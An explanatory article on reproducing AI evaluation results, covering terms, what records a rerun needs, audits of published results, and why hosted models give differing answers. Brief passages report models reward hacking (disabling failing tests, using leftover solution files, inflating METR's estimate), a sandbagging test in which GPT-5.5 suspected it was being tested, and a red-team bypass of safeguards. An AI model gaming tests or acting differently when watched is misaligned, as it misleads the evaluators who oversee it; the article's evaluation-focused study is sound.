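# Reproducing AI evaluation results, and using shared cloud platforms and automated laboratories to check them independently

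## What counts as reproducing an AI evaluation result

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system that produces a score or a finding. Developers publish evaluation results alongside new models, and businesses and governments rely on them when deciding whether to adopt a system. Each published result is a claim that a given system, tested in a given way, reached a given score. Reproducing the result means checking that claim by repeating the test. What the check can establish depends greatly on who repeats the test and how much of it they repeat.

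The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". In the same document, it invited comments on draft guidance until the end of March 2026.

Computing research has had the problem for longer. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) collects several attempts to measure reproducibility. Collberg and Proebsting tried to run the code behind 601 papers on computer systems. They succeeded with 32.3% when they had little time and no contact with the authors, and with 54.0% when they had plenty of time and could write to an author. Raff tried to obtain the results of 255 papers without using the authors' code, and succeeded with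 63.5%. A success rate for reproduction means little until one knows what the researchers counted as success. These figures don't show that outsiders do better without the original code, because Collberg and Proebsting tested only whether code would run, Raff tested whether the results could be obtained, and the two studies used different papers.

### The parts of an evaluation

The smallest unit of an evaluation is the task, a single problem with a defined input and a criterion for success. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing systems. For example, the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified consists of issue reports from popular Python projects. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a solution succeeds only if it makes the failing tests pass without breaking those that already worked.

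The model is the trained network that turns text into more text. On its own it cannot open a file or run a program. For that it needs a harness, the software around the model during a test: prompts, tools, memory, retries and the control loop that passes each result back for the next step. Many authors write "scaffold" for the same thing. A model in such a harness, working towards a goal over many steps, is an agent, and Anthropic points out that anyone who evaluates an agent evaluates the harness and the model together. The score therefore belongs to the pair. (Anthropic also has the term "evaluation harness", for the separate machinery that hands out tasks, records attempts and adds up results.)

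The test sandbox is the isolated computing environment where an agent writes and runs code during an evaluation. It is usually a container, which packages a program with the files it depends on, or a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. The isolation limits the damage an agent can do and makes the test easier to move to other machines, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network is a group of government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union.

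Regulators use the word "sandbox" differently. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority lets a firm try an AI product for a limited time under supervision. It may not involve any isolated software.

The grader turns an output into a score. It can be a test suite, a matching rule, a person or another model. It may work from the transcript or from the state of the environment after the attempt. The transcript, which some papers call the "trajectory", is the full record of what the system received, wrote and did in one attempt. It can conflict with the state of the environment. In Anthropic's example, a booking agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

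The last step is combining many attempts into one score. Suppose an agent solves a task on 75% of its attempts and gets three tries. The chance that all three succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Both are legitimate measures, and a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell which one the developer used.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer reports that its agent solves 320 of the 500 coding tasks in a benchmark (64%). A third-party evaluator, an organisation that runs or checks an evaluation but is not the developer, tests the same agent on the same benchmark and finds that it solves 305 (61%). Has the evaluator reproduced the result?

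The missing 15 tasks could have one cause or several. A newer or older model may be running under the same name, a different company may be serving it, its numerical precision may be reduced, or the serving software may have a bug. The two runs may have used different sampling settings, reasoning effort, prompt wording, harness versions, tools, permissions, numbers of retries, or limits on time, memory or tokens. Safeguards may have made the model refuse some tasks. The test sandbox may have had different software packages or internet access, or contained files left over from an earlier attempt. The task list may have been corrected or shortened, or the test suite changed. The teams may have used different grading models, combined attempts by different rules, treated crashed runs differently, or disagreed about which shortcuts counted as solutions. The developer may have published its best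 run. Some or all of the gap could also be run-to-run variation, the spread of scores that occurs even when nobody deliberately changes the setup.

Without good records, nobody can trace a gap between results to its cause. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that two agent systems failed on the same 28 prompts. The records did not show whether those tasks were hard, whether something they needed was unavailable, or whether the two systems shared a limitation of the model.

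### Four levels of checking

Re-scoring, which means grading stored outputs again without running the model, requires the fewest resources of any check. The outside team runs the grader on the developer's 500 outputs. If 320 pass, the published score follows from those outputs. If a grader of a different design also passes about 320, the score does not depend on quirks of the first grader. Re-scoring doesn't show whether the agent would produce such outputs again. But because the outputs are fixed, any disagreement must come from the grading, and no other check isolates a cause as clearly.

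In a repetition, the same team runs the same setup again. If the developer's later scores cluster around the published 64%, that figure did not come from a lucky run. The developer also learns how much its scores vary between runs. Consistent scores do not rule out a mistake in the setup, because the mistake would affect every run.

Reproduction means that a different team runs the same setup from the shared record, as the team with 61% was trying to do. Success shows that the record is complete enough for outsiders to follow, and that the score does not depend on the developer's own machines or undocumented habits. Gundersen argues in *Improving reproducibility of artificial intelligence research to increase trust and productivity* that getting the same output from the same code, data and supporting software shows only that the result generalises to different computers. For AI evaluations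 that is probably a little harsh, because the developer has a commercial interest in the score and it is useful to know that a party without that interest can obtain it.

Replication departs furthest from the original evaluation, because a different team tests the same claim with its own setup or new tasks. The team might write several hundred new coding problems or build its own harness. The score need not be 64% again, since the new problems may be harder, but the conclusion must still hold, for instance that this agent does better than its predecessor. If it does, the claim holds beyond the original 500 tasks.

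A failed replication is harder to interpret. Desai and colleagues rank the kinds of check by rigour and propose that the more rigorous kind should generally take precedence when findings conflict. That rule needs some care with AI agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that a model's poor performance with an unsuitable prompt is little evidence of what it could do with a suitable one. Similarly, a low score from an outsider's own harness may reflect the harness rather than the model.

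### The same words in other authors

Other authors define these terms differently. Desai and colleagues cite a 2021 review of 34 definitions and interpretations that found no agreed definition, and a survey at a parallel-computing conference in which only 32% of respondents said they could accurately tell replicability, repeatability and reproducibility apart. They also describe Barba's classification, which sorts authors into three groups. The first group makes no distinction between "reproducibility" and "replicability". The second reserves "reproducibility" for regenerating results from the original data and code, and "replicability" for reaching similar findings with new data, which is close to the definitions above. The third swaps those two meanings.

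| What happens | Term here | Desai and colleagues | Gundersen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same team runs the same setup again | Repetition | Repeatability | Repeatability |
| Another team runs the original code and data without checking that they are correct | Reproduction | External repeatability | Reproducibility |
| Another team runs the original code and data and checks them | Reproduction | Dependent reproducibility | Reproducibility |
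| Another team writes its own code to the original design | Replication | Independent reproducibility | Reproducibility |
| Another team changes the data or methods on purpose | Replication | Direct replicability | Reproducibility |

The disagreement over labels reflects a disagreement about what a checker must do. Desai and colleagues argue that an outsider who reruns the code and gets the same number, without examining whether the implementation is correct, adds no material trust beyond what the original team could earn by rerunning it. Gundersen classifies reproducibility by how the checker reaches the conclusion. A study is "outcome reproducible" if it yields the same outputs, "analysis reproducible" if the outputs differ but the same analysis leads to the same conclusion, and "inferentially reproducible" if even a different analysis leads to the same conclusion. The last category includes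 a new analysis of the old outputs, so it is the closest of the three to re-scoring with a new grader.

Recent work on AI agents that redo published research also uses "reproduce" and "replicate" inconsistently. In *Scientist World* (2026), "reproduction" means implementing a paper's method and showing that it works, without having to match the exact numbers. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) uses "replicate" for nearly the same activity, in which agents receive a paper with one figure removed and try to regenerate the figure with code they write from scratch. Readers who see either word in a report on an evaluation therefore have to check what the second team reused.

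### Reproducibility and validity

A reproducible score can still be wrong. Construct validity is whether an evaluation measures the concept it is supposed to measure, and external validity is whether its results carry over from test conditions to real ones. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists internal validity, external validity and reproducibility as separate requirements for model evaluations.

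Anthropic describes a fault that an audit found in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work such as building an operating-system kernel. If a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can write a correct script and still fail. This may happen on every run, for every team. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a leading model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken, so such consistent results are a reason to suspect the task.

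Errors that raise the agent's score are just as repeatable. Reward hacking is getting credit through a shortcut in the task or the grader, without doing the intended work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mentions models that search for benchmark answers online, disable failing tests, or find solution files left in the testing environment. Suppose that the agent used such files to solve 40 of the developer's 320 solved tasks. Without those 40, the score is 280 out of 500, or 56%. If the developer shares its containers with the outside team, the containers will include the files, and a more faithful reproduction will match the inflated score more closely.

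The direction of a scoring error is not always obvious. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a flight-booking test and "failed" the task as written, although its solution was better for the customer. One evaluator might call that ingenuity and another a breach of the rules. More reruns will not settle this disagreement. Somebody has to read the transcript and say what the test was for, which is a good argument for the inspection that Desai and colleagues demand.

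### Scores and claims about matter

An outside team can reproduce a coding score by rerunning the evaluation on another computer. Other AI results end in a claim about the physical world, for example that a proposed molecule blocks an enzyme or that a predicted crystal is stable enough to make. Rerunning the model can produce the same molecule again, but testing whether it blocks the enzyme requires an experiment.

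Physical experiments are also harder to repeat. Gundersen notes that the person at the bench can influence a laboratory result, whereas a fully automated computation does not depend on who runs it, and that nobody should expect identical outputs in biology or medicine. Automated laboratories narrow this difference. In a cloud laboratory, outsiders operate instruments remotely by submitting instructions as code; in a self-driving laboratory, software also chooses the next experiment. In both, the procedure is a file that a second team could submit, much as it would rerun a harness, although samples and reagents will still vary.

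Both kinds of check are also hard for outside teams to run, because few own a chemistry laboratory or hold a developer's model or private test data. Shared cloud platforms can let these teams run a test without owning the laboratory or holding the model or data. One tool for this is a secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer that can prove which program ran while hiding the data inside.

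The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) recommends "regulatory sandboxes or AI Centers of Excellence around the country", where researchers and firms could quickly deploy and test AI tools "while committing to open sharing of data and results". Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission would enable them. Under the heading "Build an AI Evaluations Ecosystem", the plan calls for guidelines that federal agencies could use to run their own evaluations, work on the science of measuring AI models, and testbeds for piloting AI systems in secure, real-world settings. It also proposes investment in "automated cloud-enabled labs for a range of scientific fields", including materials science, chemistry and biology.

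These are recommendations. Shared data and results could be enough for re-scoring if the data include the system's outputs. A reproduction would also need the model version, the harness and the settings, which the sandbox passage does not mention. The White House justified the laboratories on the grounds that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run more experiments. Outsiders could also use the laboratories' instruments to check other people's published predictions, but the plan does not give this as a reason for building them.

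## Recording an evaluation so that others can rerun it

To explain the 15-task gap in the invented case (320 solved versus 305), the two teams would start with the developer's record of its test. A good record would let a stranger rerun the evaluation without asking the developer any questions. This is hard to achieve because a few months later the developer may have overwritten the configuration files or withdrawn the model.

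### Stating the claim

The record begins with the claim, because the claim determines which other details matter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) divides claims into three kinds, each with its own setup and evidence.

A developer may claim that its system can do a certain type of task when set up to perform as well as it credibly can, which OpenAI calls capability under strong elicitation. The evaluator should use the harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use. The report should describe them, along with the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), cost and time, and explain why the setup is a fair proxy for the claimed capability. As an example of how much the budget can matter, OpenAI cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks, where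 raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the largest budget, so the result was a lower bound on what the model could do.

A controlled comparison is a claim that one system outperforms another under a shared setup. The evaluator keeps the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and uses either one harness for all systems or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance. The report should give these conditions, the cost and the known limitations. OpenAI gives the example of METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. When METR enlarged its task suite and moved to different evaluation software, it announced the change and retested models under the new setup. Otherwise, a difference between two scores might have come from the new tasks or software.

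A claim that a system's safeguards are robust means that they withstand the strongest credible attack by a given kind of adversary. The evaluator has to describe the behaviour tested, the safeguard configuration, the attack strategy, the harness used to carry it out and the attacker's budget. UK AISI's testers found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked across the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. They then built a custom harness that kept the bypass in place from one turn to the next. If they had tried only simple prompts, their results could not have supported a claim about stronger attacks.

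The developer's 64% could support a claim about capability or a claim to beat a competitor. An outside team that gets 61% with a cruder harness has hardly contradicted the capability claim. But if the developer claims to beat a competitor that scored 62%, the three-point gap between the two teams is larger than the claimed two-point lead, and the outside team also needs the competitor's record to check the claim.

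OpenAI has a stake in these rules because they would govern tests of its own models, and it asks evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex, its own coding agent. But strong elicitation doesn't always make a developer look good, because it raises scores in risk assessments as well as in advertising. A more serious limitation is that the playbook doesn't settle how to test claims about what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do.

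### The record, field by field

Here is a record for the 64% result, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry for the 64% result | What an outside team might do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Capability under strong elicitation: the agent solves 64% of the tasks with the tools and budget below | Test a different claim |
| Model version and date | Snapshot of 12 May 2026, through the developer's own interface, 18–20 May | Call a newer model with the same name |
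| Sampling settings | Temperature 1.0, top-p 0.95, high reasoning effort, at most 32,000 tokens per reply | Use the provider's current defaults |
| Prompts | Full system prompt and task template, as files | Reword the instructions |
| Harness commit | Commit 7c41e9a; shell and file editor, no web search; two retries after a failed tool call | Download a later version |
| Container image | One digest per task; no internet access | Install newer packages |
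| Resource limits | 4 processor cores, 16 GB of memory, 60 minutes per task | Cut off slow attempts |
| Token budget | 2 million tokens per task, input and output together | Stop the agent earlier or later |
| Task list | All 500 task identifiers, benchmark release 1.2 | Use a corrected or shortened list |
| Grader version | Test suite at commit 02bd5f8; a task counts as solved only if all its tests pass | Apply newer or looser tests |
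| Number of runs | One run, one attempt per task | Compare an average with a single run |
| Excluded attempts | None of the 500 tasks; the developer reran seven attempts that crashed | Count crashes as failures |
| Transcripts | All 507, with the final code and test logs | Guess why individual tasks failed |

Several of these entries are useful because they identify one exact object. A commit identifies one state of a program's code. A digest is a fingerprint calculated from the contents of a container image, so an altered image has a different digest even if its name stays the same. Only the provider of a commercial model can inspect its files, so outsiders usually have no comparable identifier and must record a version name and the dates of the test instead.

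Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each token is. Top-p restricts that choice to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach the given value. The reasoning effort and the limit on reply length affect how much work the model does before it answers, and a limit that is too low can cut off a correct solution.

Readers can also use the budget to calculate the expected cost per success, as OpenAI recommends for tests with repeated attempts. If each attempt in the invented case cost $3, the 500 attempts would cost $1,500 in total, or about $4.70 per solved task. The calculation matters more when the capability is dangerous. An attack that costs $10 per attempt and works 2% of the time costs about $500 per success, which many attackers could afford.

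Excluded attempts need their own field because exclusions can change a result substantially. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, meaning that the agent could be expected to complete tasks that take a person about that long. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and without them the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Anyone trying to reproduce the change would need to know which attempts METR had disqualified and why. Crashes raise the same issue on a smaller scale. If the outside team in the invented case also had seven crashes and counted them as failures, those crashes could explain up to seven of the 15 missing tasks.

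Transcripts take up the most storage, but the two teams can probably answer the most questions with them. If the outside run solved 15 fewer tasks than the developer's run, a result for each task lets the teams see how the runs differed. The outside run may have failed on 15 tasks that the developer's run solved and matched it on the rest, which suggests a specific cause, such as a missing software package. Or it may have failed on 40 tasks that the developer's run solved and solved 25 that the developer's run failed, which looks more like chance.

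Transcripts can also change how an undisputed score is interpreted. OpenAI describes a test by Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, that gave GPT-5.5 a reason to do badly because high scores might block its deployment. The model still answered correctly, but this is less reassuring because its reasoning traces, the records of its intermediate reasoning, contained clear signs that it suspected a test in 52% of these samples, compared with 0% of the comparison samples.

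### What published results leave out

Few published results come with anything like this record. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined public data on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the minimum fields needed to rerun the test.

The minimum information to record for a rerun is very small. Reuel and colleagues based their full reporting framework on 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, and on interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff. Their reproducibility check kept only two fields, the temperature and the maximum number of tokens, plus the harness, evaluation plan and evaluation limits for agent benchmarks. The maximum number of tokens was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. For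 agent benchmarks, the plan and the limits were always missing.

The check is lenient in ignoring random seeds and hardware, so a result could pass even if nobody could rerun it. It may also be harsh, because much of the data comes from leaderboards and automatic converters, and a temperature that a developer published in a separate document could count as missing. The 96.5% therefore describes what a reader can find in the collected public data. Developers may well have better records in their own files, but they don't seem to publish them. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outsider, none of the basic fields were filled in for the developers' entries, compared with an average of 16.6% for the outsiders' entries.

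Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, so hardly any published score can be compared with a second one. That single party was often someone other than the developer. Results from developers alone made up 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. Where different organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be harmless, because the threshold doesn't allow for run-to-run variation.

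Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies*, tried to rerun published research despite gaps in what had been recorded. They collected 85 papers with language-model experiments from two software-engineering conferences held in 2024, and 69 of these used OpenAI's models. Eighteen of the 69 seemed at first to come with complete, runnable code and data, but only five did.

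None of the 69 papers was fully reproduced, as secondary accounts tend to report, but 64 of them never reached a comparison of results. For the other five, the team ran selected experiments up to 30 times each, with a spending limit of $500 per study, and calculated a 95% range from its own scores. It counted an original figure as reproducible if it fell inside that range. By this test, two studies were partly reproducible and three were not.

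The widest gap was in a study of translating code between programming languages. The original paper reported 79.9% successful translations from Python, while the reruns ranged from 45.6% to 55.3%. The paper named the model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version, and they had to build the software environment themselves. Either choice could have caused the difference, or the original figure could have been wrong. At the other extreme, 25 of 32 figures in a study of log files fell within the range of the reruns.

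Most of the obstacles were mundane. Thirty-five of the 85 papers shared no code or data, and another 15 shared too little to use. Eight identified their model only by terms like "ChatGPT", and only 29 gave the temperature. About a year after the conferences had certified 15 or 16 of the code packages as reusable (the paper gives both counts), eight no longer met the requirements.

The study covers one field and one model provider, and the team chose not to ask the original authors for help, so an outsider who did ask might have got further. The study also does not show that good records produce matching scores. Among the five studies, a fixed model version was not associated with better results, although five cases are far too few to settle that.

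An older study gives some evidence that sharing helps. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, Gundersen, Cappelen and colleagues (2024) took 30 highly cited AI papers and dropped eight whose data or hardware they could not get. They at least partly reproduced half of the remaining 22. The rate was 86% for papers that shared both code and data, and 33% for papers that shared only data (presumably 6 of 7 and 5 of 15). Those are small numbers, and researchers who share their code may simply be more careful.

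### Reporting schemes

Every Eval Ever is a common data format for evaluation results, with a public repository that anyone can add to. As Reuel and colleagues describe it, the format holds both overall scores and results for single tasks, and has fields for the sampling settings, the prompt template and the evaluator's relationship to the developer. Converters translate the output of widely used evaluation programs, such as Inspect AI, into the format. This is an advantage over forms that people fill in by hand, which Reuel and colleagues say evaluators have rarely adopted. But converters can only copy settings that somebody saved. The audit took its data on evaluation runs from this same repository, and most of the fields it checked were blank.

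NIST AI 800-2, NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations, is voluntary and covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language summary, the draft emphasizes documenting settings such as temperature and reasoning effort, and gives a limit of 500,000 weighted tokens as an example of a fixed budget for an agent. Commenters at Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective alongside accuracy. That would probably make repeated runs a normal part of the record.

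In late November 2026, NIST's list of updates still showed no final version of AI 800-2. The centre responsible has meanwhile changed its name from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has also issued another draft for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, and "uplift" is the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. The delay also matters outside the United States because the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the AAIMES Network of government evaluators from different countries, does not cover agent evaluations and refers readers to AI 800-2, among other documents, for harness design and sandbox configuration.

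Canada's guidance is broader and less technical. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the country's innovation ministry (ISED), sets a minimum of five items: the purpose of the evaluation, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations with their statistical uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. For grading, the evaluator should give the version and prompt of any model used, the instructions given to any human graders, and how far people checked any automatic scores.

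These schemes serve different readers. An outside team rerunning the 64% evaluation needs exact settings, preferably in a machine-readable file, and the Canadian list is too general for that. A hospital deciding whether to buy the agent would learn more from the purpose and the conflicts of interest than from a commit number. OpenAI's playbook is between the two, with a detailed list of budgets and harness choices but no entry for the container image or the grader's version. A single report can serve both groups. In its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, CAISI lists its own evaluations and the developer's self-reported results as separate sources and puts the evaluation setup in an appendix.

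### Reasons to withhold details

Evaluators have good reasons not to publish everything. Released benchmark tasks may end up in the training data of later models, whose scores then partly reflect memory, a problem called contamination. ISED warns that withholding a small sample of tasks gives little protection, because developers can also use the released tasks to generate similar ones for training.

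Some tasks are also dangerous to publish. A test of knowledge about chemical weapons may contain correct answers about how to make them, and a complete record of a successful attack on a model's safeguards shows others how to repeat it. Both concerns apply to DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for harm, which the company Scale AI developed with CAISSI. Scale's Max Fenkell argues in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* that models overfit to widely distributed tests and that people can trust the results only if the data stay private.

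Outsiders cannot find a broken task or a wrong answer key in a test they cannot read. Evaluators may still need to withhold the parts of a record that could reveal the tasks, which for the 64% result are the task list, container images, grader, transcripts and some of the prompts. But they can publish the model version, temperature, token budget, resource limits and number of runs without revealing the tasks, so concern about leaked or hazardous tasks does not justify the missing temperatures in the audit.

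Several methods partly address the problem of sensitive fields. Evaluators can put a unique sequence of characters, called a canary string, in published test files and later check whether a model has seen it. This may detect contamination but does not prevent it. They can also keep part of the benchmark secret and compare scores on the secret and public parts. Suppose that 100 of the 500 tasks had never been public, and that the agent solved 272 of the 400 public tasks (68%) but only 48 of the secret ones (48%). The total would still be 320, but if both sets were equally hard, the gap would be a strong sign of contamination.

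When the whole dataset is hazardous, ISED recommends publishing the methods used to create and validate it, general information about its contents, and perhaps some synthetic examples. Governments and other trusted bodies could receive more detail, and the model's developer could receive the details of any vulnerability. The evaluator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the withheld files, so that anyone who later gained access could confirm that these were the files used in the original test.

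Another option is for a third party to keep the data and run the tests, and some shared cloud platforms now offer confidential reruns of this kind. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, in July 2026 NIST opened a programme that tests submitted models on datasets the developers never see, starting with models that handle both images and text. NIST scores all models on the same metrics, and developers learn how theirs compare with the others. Readers of the results still have to trust that NIST's hidden tasks are sound.

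## Getting the same answers from the same model

Even if the developer's record is complete and the outside team copies every setting in it, the model may answer differently. The hardware may add the same numbers in another order, the company hosting the model may cut its answers short, or the developer may have changed the model without changing its name. The number of these causes the team can remove depends mostly on whether it runs the model itself.

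### Rounding and the order of the sums

At temperature 0 a model always chooses the most probable next token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round numbers. They store most numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a limited number of digits, and they round again after every addition. Imagine a computer that keeps three digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts from the left, it gets 1,230 + 4 = 1,234, which it rounds to 1,230. Adding the second 4 gives 1,234 again, so the total is also rounded to 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

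A language model computes sums with thousands of terms for every token, commonly in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three decimal digits. Because of rounding, adding the same terms in a different order can change the result slightly. The order depends partly on how many requests the server is handling. Providers group requests from different users into batches, and the programs that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor (GPU), known as kernels, divide up a sum differently for small and large batches to keep the whole chip busy. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He argues that this dependence on batch size is the main reason hosted models vary at temperature 0. The variation looks random to users because they cannot see how busy the server is.

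Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, attributed the changing order of calculations to the scheduling of parallel threads on the GPU. Horace He disagrees. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time, and he points out that generating text normally involves no step whose result depends on which thread finishes first. If he is right, the problem is easier to fix, because programmers can write kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. The measurements by Yuan and colleagues hold either way, because the team deliberately varied the batch size and hardware.

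The type of GPU also matters, because the software selects different kernels for different chips, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues explain in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

These rounding differences are tiny, and they change the text only where two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model in one setup gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another setup, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the word chosen, so the two answers can end up very different. Cooper and colleagues found that at about 1% of positions, the leading token was at most about 10% more probable than the runner-up. At that rate, a 5,000-token answer would have about 50 near-ties.

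### How far the answers drift

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, an open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. They then split, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so different text doesn't always mean a different answer.

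Yuan and colleagues measured how scores varied when they ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature 0 on 12 setups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. Their best-known figure is a 9% variation in accuracy on the mathematics test AIME'24 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. This is the standard deviation across the 12 setups, and it amounts to fewer than three of the test's 30 problems. On MATH500, the same model's standard deviation was about one percentage point, or five of the 500 problems, even though more than 90% of its answers diverged in wording at some point. Most of these differences must have left the result unchanged or cancelled each other out.

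A standard deviation of five tasks would make the 15-task gap in the invented case unusual but not impossible. But coding agents take many more steps than a model solving a mathematics problem, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) found that the agents' scores on a whole benchmark vary between runs even at temperature 0.

### Fixing the order, and what it costs

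The most direct remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the size of the batch. When He switched to such kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. Generating 1,000 short replies from a smaller model on one GPU took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds after he improved one component. The improved version still took about 60% longer than the standard software, although Thinking Machines had put little effort into optimising the kernels.

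Batch-invariant kernels may give different results on another type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on four benchmarks using three types of NVIDIA GPU. With ordinary BF16 arithmetic at temperature 0, the output text differed between at least two GPU types for 31% to 100% of the problems, depending on the model and benchmark. When they kept the GPU type the same and changed only the random seed, the outputs differed in 0% to 25% of the comparisons.

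Higher precision makes the rounding errors smaller, so they change the outcome of fewer near-ties. When Yuan and colleagues switched from BF16 to the 32-bit format FP32, the share of MATH500 answers that diverged fell from over 90% to 2.2%. But FP32 doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the model in 16 bits and calculates in 32. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

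Cooper and colleagues went further and fixed the order of the largest sums for all three GPU types. The text was then identical on every GPU in 11 of their 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and differed on one problem in the twelfth. Their method was 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. However, they tested it only on NVIDIA chips, and they tested repeatability only on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

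Customers of a hosted model can't use any of these remedies because they don't control the serving software. They can instead run the test many times and average the scores. Yuan and colleagues also sampled at temperature 0.7 from the model with the 9% variation. Across six setups, the standard deviation of the average scores was 1.7 percentage points with 16 runs per setup and 0.4 points with 64.

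Averaging several runs is also better for estimating how good the model is. Even a perfectly repeatable temperature-0 run is only one measurement, and another GPU might have given an equally legitimate score a few points away. Exact repeatability is more useful for finding faults. If two teams' outputs match token for token, they can rule out the whole serving setup as the cause of a gap in their scores and look at the grading.

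Some differences that look like rounding effects have simpler causes. Llama 3.2's prompt template normally inserts the current date. Cooper and colleagues noticed that when their runs continued past midnight, otherwise identical tests used different prompts. This alone caused divergence of up to 37.6% where there would have been none. They fixed the date in all their reported experiments. Evaluators can spot this kind of problem if they save the final prompt the model received, not only the template.

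### The same open model from different providers

An open model's trained weights are public, so anyone may host it, and many companies sell access to the same model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own benchmark tests, compared providers for several open models, including gpt-oss-120B, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. It tested each model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions, changing only the provider and averaging four runs. The scores differed between providers for every model, though by varying amounts.

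Several of the causes had little to do with the model's ability. Some providers returned empty or cut-off answers before reaching the token limit. Others cut answers short by enforcing lower limits than they advertised. OpenRouter, the service that passed on the requests, never sent the correct reasoning-effort setting to one provider, Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same there at low, medium and high effort. An evaluator who saw only those three scores might conclude that extra reasoning doesn't help this model.

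Other providers returned rate-limit errors, meaning they rejected requests because too many had arrived. Epoch AI retried each question up to three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, so a provider that rejected ten questions the model would have answered correctly would lose five percentage points. The results therefore reflect both the provider's reliability and the quality of the answers. This is reasonable for comparing providers, because a customer who gets no answer is no better off than one who gets a wrong answer. The method is poor for comparing models, though, and Epoch AI doesn't use it for the scores on its benchmarking hub, where it normally clears the errors first. Some of the smaller gaps between providers may also be chance, since Epoch AI saw differences of around six points on this test even without changing the setup.

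The provider experiment is still a strong reason for caution with new models. Providers served the recent GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3, and evaluators are usually in a hurry to test just-released models. Epoch AI in effect advises evaluators to calibrate by trying to match a known score through their chosen provider before they trust a new score. Evaluators could use the developer's own service as the reference, but it often gives weaker guarantees about data security, so they may not want to send it private test questions.

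The interface used to reach a model can also affect its scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reported a difference of 23 percentage points on the customer-service benchmark tau-bench between its own interface and the standard one that most providers offer. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer interface. Both companies have a reason to promote their own interfaces, but an outside team can check the figures cheaply by running a few tasks through each interface.

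### The software that runs the model

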